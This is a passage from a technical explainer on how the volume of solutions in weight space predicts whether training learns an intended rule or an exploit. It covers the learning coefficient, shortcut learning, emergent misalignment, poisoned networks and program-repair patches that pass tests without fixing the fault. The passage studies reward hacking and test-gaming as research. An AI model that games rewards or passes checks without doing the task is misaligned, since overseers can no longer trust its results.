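Gradient descent was ahead in every comparison, by 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and by 5 to 14 points with 600. When Pakman and colleagues ran the same comparison with SGD, it led by 7 to 12 points at 600 images. The gap narrowed in all 12 comparisons from 30 to 300 images, but in only eight from 300 to 600. Most of the increases in the other four were about a point or less, well within the variation between training runs.

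A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink as both scores approach 100%. Relative to gradient descent's error rate, the gap between random solutions and gradient descent narrowed on Fashion-MNIST but widened on MNIST. With 30 MNIST images, the base network's typical random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many.

### Why more data helps random sampling

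Each extra training image rules out the networks that get it wrong, which are more likely to be inaccurate ones. A network that labels 60% of all images correctly is twice as likely to get a randomly chosen image right as one that labels 30% correctly. Thirty images therefore increase the volume of 60% networks relative to 30% networks by a factor of about 2^30, or a billion. Inaccurate networks start out far more numerous, so they still dominate when there are few images. As images are added, the typical remaining network is more accurate, and the remaining networks are more alike. Pakman and colleagues found that the peak in the counts grew sharper with more data for every network and dataset. When typical solutions are nearly as good as unusual ones, it matters less which kind gradient descent finds.

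Training set size probably does not explain the whole conflict. Pakman and colleagues describe the training sets in Yang and colleagues' experiments as large, but they ranged from 40 points to 2,500 images, and the smallest was barely larger than the largest set in Peleg and Hein's comparison. However, 40 examples may be plenty for an easy task.

A theorem by Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, helps to say what counts as plenty. They consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D with weights drawn uniformly, within fixed limits, from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d could produce the correct labels, the random network's error rate is, with high probability, at most about

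w × d × W × D / n,

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The reason is that the large network can imitate the small one in an enormous number of ways, which together take up far more volume than the badly generalising weights once n is large enough. If the small network has width 10 and depth 3 and the large one has width 1,000 and depth 10, the product is 300,000, so the bound guarantees nothing until there are well over 300,000 examples. Random solutions may do well much sooner, since this is only an upper limit on their error. The theorem covers continuous weights, which Pakman and colleagues' experiments did not. A version for partly corrupted labels gives a weaker limit that rises with the number of corrupted examples.

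### A partly circular explanation

Pakman and colleagues also object to the volume hypothesis as an explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the data used to test it, so "generalising volume" depends on the test data as well as the network and training set. They call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundation. If "good" solutions are those that match the chosen test data, then saying that training succeeds because good solutions are common comes close to restating that it succeeds. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, because the probability that random weights compute a given function does not depend on the test data.

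In the coin game described earlier, the rule "run to the end" has the same volume whether the test levels put the coin at the end, where the rule succeeds, or somewhere else, where it fails. Comparing V_exploit with V_intended is still possible, but someone must first specify how to tell an exploit from an intended solution, and the training data is not enough to determine that.

### What this means for exploits

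These results support using volume as a rough guide where the training data are plentiful and mostly clean, and the guide is more reliable when the difference in volume is larger. In Mingard and colleagues' main experiment, the training and Bayesian probabilities of a function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. If the probabilities of an exploit and an intended solution were each off by that much in opposite directions, their ratio would be off by a factor of 100. An error that large could reverse a 5-to-1 difference in volume, but not a million-to-one difference. With a few dozen examples, or with many wrong labels, even the most common kind of random solution can be a poor guide to what training finds.

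More data does not necessarily make an exploit less likely. More images helped random sampling because bad solutions got some of them wrong. An exploit that scores perfectly on every training example loses no volume when more examples of the same kind are added. In the coin game, for example, thousands of extra levels with the coin at the end would not have separated the two rules. Madhow and Wang's guarantee has the same limit, because it applies only to error on new examples from the same source as the training data, where both rules give the same answers.

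None of these experiments included an exploit, meaning a rule that scores as well as the intended one but for the wrong reason. In each, the alternative to a good solution was a network that made more mistakes on ordinary test data. Applying the results to exploits assumes that gradient descent also tends to find the rule with the larger volume when both rules score equally well, an assumption that needs to be tested separately.

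## Measuring the volume around a trained solution

Wang–Landau sampling is far too slow for a language model. A faster approach is to start from a single trained network and measure how far its weights can move before its loss or behaviour changes noticeably.

### Why flatness is a poor measure

The oldest measure of this kind is flatness. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low across a wide region of weights around it, and sharp if that region is narrow. Researchers usually measure sharpness by the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. One early argument for preferring flat minima was that their weights can be specified less precisely and so have a shorter description.

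Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that the curvature of the loss can change while the network's function stays the same. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged. For example, a network with one input, one ReLU unit and one output computes a × b × x when a and x are positive. If it should return 1 for x = 1, its squared error is (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. At such a point, the curvature in the steepest direction is 2(a² + b²). This is 4 for a = b = 1 and about 200 for a = 10 and b = 0.1, so the second network is 50 times as sharp although it computes the same function.

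Measuring the size of the low-loss region does not help by itself. In this example, the region follows the curve ab = 1 to infinity and has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues proved that essentially every minimum in a ReLU network with one hidden layer also has a low-loss region of infinite volume, so they are all equally flat by this measure.

*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that correcting for the scale of whole layers is not enough, because rescaling individual neurons can still change the measures. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) removes the redundant directions, which leave the network's function unchanged, before measuring flatness. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) questions whether flatter minima are generally better and relates sharpness to the complexity of the learned function.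 On that view, a flat minimum may only mean that the network has learned a simple function, which could be an exploit.

Curvature also fails to distinguish a direction where the loss never rises from one where it rises as the fourth power of the distance. It is zero in both, although the low-loss region is much narrower in the second.

### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, covers models in which many weight settings compute the same function. It describes how fast the volume of good weights shrinks as the tolerated loss falls. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply it to the neighbourhood of a single solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's. For small ε,

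V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. The exact formula can include an extra factor, a power of log(1/ε), that changes much more slowly. Three losses with only two weights show how λ works.

| Loss near the solution | λ | Effect of a tolerance 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² (both weights matter) | 1 | area falls 100-fold |
| w₁² (the second weight is free) | 1/2 | area falls 10-fold |
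| w₁² × w₂⁴ | 1/4 | area falls about 3-fold |

If the loss rises quadratically in every direction from the solution, λ is d/2, where d is the number of weights in the network. Redundant weights lower λ. Halving a small tolerance adds about λ bits to the description of the region, so λ also measures complexity. Lau and colleagues proved that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged. In the example above, λ is 1/2 both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1.

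The coefficient λ gives the rate at which volume shrinks as the tolerance falls, but the volume also depends on a constant c. At a tolerance of 0.01, a solution with λ = 20 has 10^60 times the volume of one with λ = 50 if their constants are equal. It would have the smaller volume if its constant were more than 10^60 times smaller. The constants matter less as the tolerance falls, but real training stops at a nonzero loss, so they can still affect which volume is larger.

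### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues infer λ from how much the loss rises when the weights move at random around the trained solution. They choose the random process so that weights with an excess loss of ε turn up in proportion to their volume times e^(−nβε). Here n is the number of training examples and β is 1/log n, with natural logarithms throughout. If the volume follows the scaling law, the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). Rearranging gives the estimate

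λ ≈ nβ × (average loss during sampling − loss of the trained network).

With 100,000 examples, nβ is about 8,686, so an average rise of 0.0058 in the loss means that λ is about 50.

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step combines a gradient step on a small batch, a pull back towards the trained weights and random noise. Lau and colleagues tested it on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units such as ReLU and whose exact coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million weights. For ResNet18, an image network, the true value is unknown, so they compared only networks that differed in one training setting. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower estimated coefficient and better test accuracy.

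SGLD is not guaranteed to converge, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that tuning it can take a lot of work when the right answer is unknown. The main difficulty, described in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), is choosing nβ. If nβ is too small, the sampler may move into another solution's basin, and if it is too large, the sampler barely moves and the estimate becomes noisy.

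Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested SGLD on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained solution. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, it overwhelmed the information from the loss.

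They therefore varied one component of the model at a time and kept only samples that preserved its predictions. Within these limits, curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate. They also found no clear gap between directions that mattered and directions that did not, so the estimate kept growing, without settling on a single value of λ, as they gave small rises in loss more weight.

### Trading loss against volume

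The coefficient's main use is to predict which of two solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer. The learner starts with a probability distribution over weights and gets the posterior distribution by multiplying the probability of each setting by e^(−nL), where L is that setting's average loss on n examples. A region's share of the posterior depends on the total of this product over the region, and the region's free energy F is minus the logarithm of that total.

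Most of the total comes from weights whose loss is within roughly 1/n of the region's lowest loss. By the scaling law, their volume is about n^(−λ). The total is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), which gives

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The region with the lower free energy is more probable, and a difference of D gives it odds of e^D to 1. The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the volume term grows only with log n.

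Suppose the intended solution has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 50, while the exploit has a loss of 0.012 and λ = 20. The exploit's higher loss adds 0.002n to its free energy, and the intended solution's higher λ adds 30 log n to its own.

| Training examples | Exploit's penalty for loss | Intended solution's penalty for volume | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 207 | 10^89 to 1 for the exploit |
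| 15,000 | 30 | 288 | 10^112 to 1 for the exploit |
| 100,000 | 200 | 345 | 10^63 to 1 for the exploit |
| 180,000 | 360 | 363 | 20 to 1 for the exploit |
| 200,000 | 400 | 366 | 10^15 to 1 for the intended solution |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 414 | 10^689 to 1 for the intended solution |

The penalties are equal when n / log n = 30 / 0.002 = 15,000, at about 180,000 examples. Up to 15,000 examples, more data strengthens the preference for the exploit. Near 180,000 examples, an 11% increase in the data turns odds of 20 to 1 for the exploit into overwhelming odds against it.

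If new examples exposed the exploit and widened the loss gap from 0.002 to 0.02 without changing the coefficients, the crossover would fall to about 14,000 examples.

If the two losses are exactly equal, as in the original coin game, the solution with the lower coefficient is favoured by a margin that grows with the data. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) derives this result for computer programs. If the exploit has both the lower loss and the lower coefficient, both terms favour it, and more data never changes that. If the exploit has a lower loss but a higher coefficient, the reverse of the worked example, the intended solution is favoured while data is scarce and the exploit is favoured once there is enough data.

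### Measuring the volume itself

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume at a chosen tolerance instead of the rate at which it shrinks. They start at the trained weights, pick a random direction and find the distance at which the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. They measure the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and usually set the limit at 0.01. In a space of d dimensions, the ordinary volume is proportional to the dth power of this distance, averaged over random directions.

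That power makes the average very hard to estimate. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the region extends 1% further counts about 10^134,000 times as much. Random sampling nearly always misses the longest directions, so the simple estimate is typically millions of orders of magnitude too low. Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often, using statistics that the Adam optimiser already collects during training, and then correct for this bias. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of k or more is at most 1 in k, so their figure for Pythia 31M is effectively a lower bound, and the true volume could be far larger.

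Scherlis and Belrose also compared a normal image network with a "poisoned" one, both with 3.4 million weights. They trained the poisoned network to fit the ordinary training images while doing badly on a separate set. It ended with the smaller volume, even when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, where the two networks performed alike. For much of training, however, its volume was larger. It fell below the normal network's volume only after about 30,000 steps, around the time the poisoned network also became clearly worse on new images.

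This result is encouraging for detecting complicated bad behaviour, since the poisoned network had to learn a set of mistakes as well as the task. But a small volume is not a general warning sign, because an exploit that is simpler than the intended solution should have the larger volume. We also cannot distinguish a simple exploit from a simple correct solution by volume alone.

### Applications to language models

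Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, checked estimates of the coefficient against another measure of complexity. They rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss had risen by 0.5. A solution with more volume around it should tolerate coarser rounding. Over a wide range of training checkpoints, the number of values needed to stay within that limit rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98).

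This supports using the coefficient to compare checkpoints of the same model, but it does not show that the estimates have the right scale. The fit would be just as good if the true coefficients were twice the estimated ones. In the worked example, doubling both coefficients would move the crossover from about 180,000 examples to about 386,000. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

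In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used sampling around a trained model to reduce a bias in reward models that reinforcement learning can exploit. A reward model is a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer, and its scores are used as the reward for training another model. Reward models often favour long or heavily formatted answers. This bias is partly in the data, since people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs in several public datasets.

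Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with 9 billion weights, then sampled other weights near the trained ones. For each training pair, they checked whether samples with a lower loss on that pair also tended to have a lower loss on test questions where style pointed to the wrong answer. They used these relationships to adjust how much each pair counted in training, and retrained the model. Accuracy on the misleading questions rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. On questions where style pointed to the right answer, it fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, so overall accuracy barely changed.

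The method needs a trained, biased model and a test that reveals the bias, so it repairs a known problem. But the new weights for the training pairs also reduced the bias in models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family, without any new sampling. Measurements on a small model might therefore help improve the training data before someone trains a larger one.

### Applications to reinforcement learning

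*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the free-energy formula for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. Regret is the gap between the best possible return and the return a policy earns. The proof requires conditions that hold, for example, when the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. Under this formula, the learner can prefer a simpler policy to a better one until it has seen enough attempts at the task.

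Elliott and colleagues' experiment used a mouse looking for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Training typically passed through three stages. The researchers averaged the estimated coefficient over 25 runs.

| Policy | Average estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Move up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| Head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
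| Go straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell and the coefficient rose sharply at each transition, as the theory predicted. Stopping training during the second stage would have produced a corner-seeking mouse, much like the agent in the coin game. The corner policy had higher regret in this experiment, so continued training could replace it. When the cheese is always in the corner, seeking the corner earns the same reward as seeking the cheese, and the mouse learns to seek the corner.

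### Using the measurements as a forecast

All of these methods start from the weights of a trained network, so comparing an exploit with the intended solution requires a trained example of each. A developer who already has the intended solution no longer needs the search. The grid experiment avoided this problem because both kinds of policy appeared in the same run. Otherwise, the most plausible use is to train both kinds of solution in a small model and assume that the comparison carries over to a larger one. The reward-model result gives some support for this assumption, although in that case weights assigned to the training data carried over, rather than a comparison of volumes.

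The estimates also cover only the neighbourhood of one setting of the weights. Reordering the units in a layer of 1,024 gives about 10^2,640 equivalent settings. These copies cancel out in a comparison of two solutions if both use the same network and neither has symmetries of its own, but different ways of computing the same behaviour do not cancel out. In the grid experiment, the coefficient gradually fell late in the third stage while the policy hardly changed, and its standard deviation across estimates in that stage was 85. A forecast for a behaviour would have to add up the volumes of all the ways to produce it.

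The free-energy formula also describes a Bayesian posterior and not the path that training takes. Elliott and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the two as an open problem. Scherlis and Belrose separate the two influences with an identity. For two regions A and B,

log [P(A) / P(B)] = log (volume of A / volume of B) + log (mean density in A / mean density in B).

P is the probability that training ends in a region, and density is how much more likely training is to reach a given point than the initial random draw was. The density term is zero at the start and changes during training. Scherlis and Belrose expect the volume term to remain larger for suitable low-loss regions, but their experiments do not measure the density term. As a more direct test, they propose estimating the size of a behaviour's basin of attraction, which is almost exactly the probability that training produces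 the behaviour.

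## Experiments in which two rules fit the data equally well

A direct test of the volume proposal needs training data that two rules fit equally well, and other data on which the rules disagree. Researchers who study shortcut learning build datasets of this kind. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In one example, a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there. They treat reward hacking as the same problem in reinforcement learning.

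The toy example in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A fully connected network learned the positions instead of the shapes, so its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut because it looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image.

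### The four-cue experiment

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple objects on a black background. The objects varied in colour, shape, scale and orientation. The training set used three values of each cue, and each value always appeared with the same values of the other three cues. For example, every object in class 1 might be a small red square tilted at a particular angle. A network could therefore label every training image correctly from any one of the four cues.

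They then tested the networks on every combination of values. Suppose small objects belonged to class 1, triangles to class 2 and blue objects to class 3. A network's answer to a small blue triangle then shows which cue it uses. A network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour defines the right answer and 33.3% when another cue does, because the two cues agree by chance in a third of the combinations. No network can score 100% on two cues, so the solution sets for the four cues do not overlap, although every network in them fits the training data.

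Scimeca and colleagues tested a feedforward network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20) and a Vision Transformer, which applies the transformer design to images. They ran the experiments ten times from different random starting weights. All three relied on colour, with scores near 100%. The feedforward network and the transformer were at chance on the other cues, while ResNet20 also showed some sensitivity to scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the class, scale took its place and the order of the remaining cues stayed the same.

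The experiment also worked with photographs of faces, though the results were less clear. When ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well, the networks relied most on ethnicity and least on age.

### Complexity, basins and paths

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order of preference with the bound described earlier, under which simple functions can take up more of the weight space. They estimated each cue's complexity by training ResNet20s of different widths on that cue alone and recording how many weights a network needed to get fewer than 1% of the training labels wrong. None of the networks achieved this for orientation, so the estimate for that cue is only a lower limit.

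They also measured basins of attraction by taking a network that relied on one cue, shifting its weights by a random amount and retraining it for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. Their measure of the basin was the size of the shift at which the retrained network stopped relying on the original cue.

| Cue | Weights needed to learn it | Order of preference | Order of basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
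| Colour | about 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | about 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | about 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | over 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The complexity ranking matches the preference ranking exactly, but the basin ranking puts shape ahead of scale. Four cues can be ranked in 24 ways, so a measure unrelated to preference would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly. It would have a 1 in 6 chance of doing at least as well as the basin ranking, with at most one neighbouring pair swapped, so the basin result is weak evidence by itself. The weight counts support only a ranking, because they are not description lengths in bits and cannot be put into the bound to predict how often training finds each cue.

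A more basic problem with using the basin measure to test the volume proposal is that it involves retraining, so the results depend on where gradient descent goes as well as on volume. If networks preferred colour only because they learn it faster, gradient descent would still reach the colour solution from distant starting points, and colour would still have the largest basin.

Distance is also a poor guide to volume. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling argument applies here too, and with so many weights, a small difference in distance can mean an enormous difference in volume.

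As a third measure, Scimeca and colleagues connected pairs of solutions that relied on different cues, using curved paths along which the training loss stayed close to zero. On the path from colour to orientation, networks relied on colour until close to the orientation end. Scimeca and colleagues take this as a sign that colour solutions are more abundant.

A single path covers very little of the space, and its shape depends on how it was found. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, also found curved low-loss paths between image networks that used different cues. Straight paths between the same networks crossed regions of high loss, even after the researchers reordered the units to align the networks. They point out that the curved paths depend on the data used to find them, so the length of each segment may partly reflect the choice of data. Estimating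 the local learning coefficient of each solution would avoid both the retraining and the choice of a path.

The curvature results were mixed. The loss rose fastest around the orientation solution, as expected. But in the face experiment, it rose faster around the gender solution than around the age solution, even though the networks preferred gender.

### When the neglected cue would work better

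Two rules can fit the training data equally well even when one is much more robust. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020; a different group from the one behind the apples and shields) built datasets in which one simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. They defined a feature's simplicity by the boundary needed to separate the classes. The simple feature needed one straight cut, while a typical complex feature had five alternating bands and needed four.

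The trained networks used only the simple feature, even though combining all the features would have made them hard to fool, because an attacker would have had to change many features at once. Shuffling all the complex features between examples changed neither the networks' predictions nor their confidence, even with 249 complex features and one simple one. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined the bias for such networks.

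Shah and colleagues found the same thing with real images, placing a handwritten 0 above every car and a handwritten 1 above every truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, and shuffling the vehicles had no effect. One of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

In another experiment, the simple feature was only 95% accurate, while each complex feature was still 100% accurate. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and made no errors on test data. Networks trained with it relied on it exclusively and scored about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, which suggests that they memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong. A flawed rule plus memorised exceptions can therefore fit the training data almost as well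 as a perfect rule, so a comparison of how well rules fit should include the exceptions the network can memorise. Neither ensembles (groups of networks that vote) nor adversarial training (which adds deliberately altered examples) made the networks use the complex features.

A network can rely less on a cue when that cue fails more often. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, used small black-and-white images that contained both a scatter of dots and a combination of symbols. When both cues were fully reliable, a network with 100 hidden units scored 96% on the dots alone and 33%, which is chance, on the symbols alone. They then made the dots misleading in 23% of the training images. The same kind of network scored 85% on the symbols alone and 77% on the dots alone, so it had learned both cues.

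Wolnitza and Dellen attribute the original preference to training speed. Networks needed about 95 epochs to learn the dots and 849 to learn the symbols. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from the volume explanation, because a cue that takes longer to learn may also have less volume.

### Predicting when a network switches

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict how much data a network needs before it abandons a simple cue for a more accurate one. They treat learning as a way of compressing the training labels. The total cost of a rule is

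cost = L + N × c,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples and c is the average number of bits needed to record each label once the rule is known. A more accurate rule has a lower c. The theory predicts that the network will use the rule with the lowest total.

Suppose a colour rule takes 500 bits to describe and another 0.5 bits to encode each label, while a shape rule takes 3,000 bits and another 0.3 per label. The colour rule gives the shorter total description up to 12,500 examples, after which the shape rule does. If colour were less reliable and needed 0.8 bits per label, the switch would come at 5,000 examples. If both rules needed the same number of bits per label, the colour rule's total would always be shorter, and the network would use colour however much data it had.

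To test this, Marty and colleagues trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5, with colours and watermarks as competing cues. They estimated L by training a network on data in which only one cue was informative and adding up the extra bits needed to encode the labels before the network had learned the cue. On this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across the settings they tried. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

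More data can also move networks from the intended solution to an exploit. The watermarks were complex, since a network had to memorise many separate patterns, but they predicted the labels better than the digits did. Networks relied on the digits at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks when they had more examples. The free-energy formula gave the same switch for an exploit that is more complex than the intended solution but fits the data better.

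### Estimating ease before training

Some measures of how easy a rule is to learn can be taken before training on data that both rules fit. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) passed images of coloured, textured shapes through networks with random weights, then tested how accurately a linear classifier could read each feature from the networks' activations. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. When they trained networks on images in which two features each predicted the label perfectly, the feature that had been easier to read before training came to dominate the activations (colour over shape, and shape over texture).

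How easily a network learns a rule depends on more than how briefly the rule can be stated in ordinary language. In one experiment in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of either one predicted the class 90% of the time. The larger the circle, the more a network relied on it, although the rule "go by the colour of the circle" is the same length at every size. When the circle was large enough, the network relied mainly on it even if it predicted the class less well than the square. The volume proposal could accommodate this if a larger object affects the output under more settings of the weights, but the experiment did not measure volumes. Hermann and colleagues also found that the bias was stronger in deeper networks and that linear models were relatively free of it.

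### Ties in reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, ran a similar test on GPT-2. They rewarded the model for writing a positive continuation of a film review when the prompt had a target feature, and a negative continuation when it didn't. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10. An irrelevant feature, the word "review" before the rating, appeared in exactly the same training prompts, so a policy that followed either feature earned the same reward.

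Before reinforcement learning, Cruz and colleagues measured how many bits a classifier needed to detect each feature from the model's internal signals. The easier the target feature was to detect relative to the irrelevant one, the more reward the trained model earned on prompts where the two disagreed. The measurement therefore partly predicted which rule the model would learn.

They then added counterexamples, which were training prompts that contained only the irrelevant feature. In the tasks with the easiest targets, the model did well on prompts of this kind without seeing any in training. In three harder tasks, it needed counterexamples in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts. Even then, it often did badly on prompts that contained only the target, because it had learned that the irrelevant feature was not enough but not that the target was.

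A network may not use the cues that look natural to people. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem, so it seemed to prefer colour to shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. Most of these agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When the line was green, many agents went to the line, but others still went to the gem, even though their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes.

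The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green grid. On a black background, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one, and this choice accounted for 56% of the variation in their choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The volume proposal would predict this even split for two rules of equal size, but someone who compared only "colour" with "shape" would have missed it.

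Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An experiment with ten training runs, like the four-cue experiment, would miss a 1-in-500 outcome 98% of the time.

### General and narrow misalignment

A related ambiguity arises in fine-tuning, which means training a language model further on a particular kind of data. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Examples of insecure code fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a general one, "behave badly".

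*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tests whether varying how the learning rate rises and falls during fine-tuning changes the outcome. None of the 29 schedules produced a model that was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. The preference for the general rule was therefore hard to change this way, at least for the one model and one type of data tested. This does not establish that the general rule has more volume, because the narrow rule may fit the data slightly less well, in which case the two rules were not tied. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a model that has learned only the narrow fault, so that they can compare the two solutions' losses and volumes.

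### Forecasting an order of preference

A developer who suspects a particular exploit can use the same approach. They can build training cases that both the exploit and the intended solution pass, train a small model several times, and test each trained model on cases where the two differ. If the models consistently learn the exploit, the developer should expect the same in similar training runs where the two solutions score equally. The experiment ranks known candidates by how often training finds them, but it does not give the probability that a larger system will learn the exploit.

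The test covers only the candidate rules that someone has thought of. In Scimeca and colleagues' face experiment, ethnicity, gender and age together could not account for the networks' perfect accuracy when all the cues agreed, which suggests that the networks also used a cue the experimenters had not labelled. Scores of how easy a cue is to learn can also miss cues. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), one such score identified a shortcut that a network learned early but could not detect a second shortcut that it learned later. A developer who relies on such a score may therefore remove the first shortcut and leave the second in place.

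## Counting correct and incorrect patches in program repair

The experiments on competing cues could only rank rules that someone had already thought of. In automatic program repair, researchers can come closer to counting every solution, because a repair system chooses from a finite list of small changes to a program. They can run the candidates through the tests, read those that pass and count how many are correct.

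### How generate-and-validate repair works

A generate-and-validate system starts with a faulty program and a set of tests. At least one test exposes the fault, and the others check behaviour that already works. The system runs the tests and ranks the program's statements by suspicion. Statements that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones rank highest. The system then applies a fixed set of changes to the most suspicious statements, such as adding a condition or swapping one variable for another. Each change is a candidate patch. A patch is called plausible if the patched program passes every test. A plausible patch that doesn't properly fix the fault is an exploit.

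In *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, Long and Rinard describe a fault in the PHP interpreter. When a program checks whether a string has a character at position 1,000, the interpreter should return a result even if the string is shorter, but the faulty version sometimes reported an error. The correct patch puts a condition in front of the statement that reports the error. A wrong patch uses the same variable in a condition that makes the function return before it has filled in its result. Both patches pass all 6,957 tests, because the one test that exposes the fault does not check that result. They are also about equally short, so description length would not help to choose between them.

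### The counts

For their 2016 analysis of search spaces, Long and Rinard ran two of their own repair systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real defects in eight large open-source programs. The two systems generate the same candidate patches but test them in different orders. Each configuration let the systems change the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements, with neither, either or both of two extensions switched on. One extension allowed more kinds of comparison in new conditions, and the other allowed small formulas as replacement values. Applying the 16 configurations to the 69 defects gave 1,104 search spaces.

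For 45 of the defects, none of the 16 spaces contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no space contained more than one correct patch, and the most for any defect was four. Long and Rinard ran both systems on these 24 defects for up to 12 hours per search space and judged every patch that passed. The table gives Prophet's totals in the standard configuration, which uses 200 statements and no extensions.

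| Program | Tests per program | Passing patches | Correct patches | Wrong patches per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| php | 8,471 | 285 | 18 | about 15 |
| All others | 12 to 773 | 2,564 | 7 | about 365 |

Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's much larger test suite. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the tests, because the programs and their defects differ in other ways. The totals cover only the candidates that Prophet reached in 12 hours, starting with those it ranked highest. But SPR, which used a different order, gave similar ratios of about 12 to 1 and 320 to 1.

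These patches were easy to judge because the correct ones were small and matched the developers' own fixes, but judging can be much harder. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches. Each patch received five judgements, which all agreed for only 118 patches.

### Random search and the deletion of features

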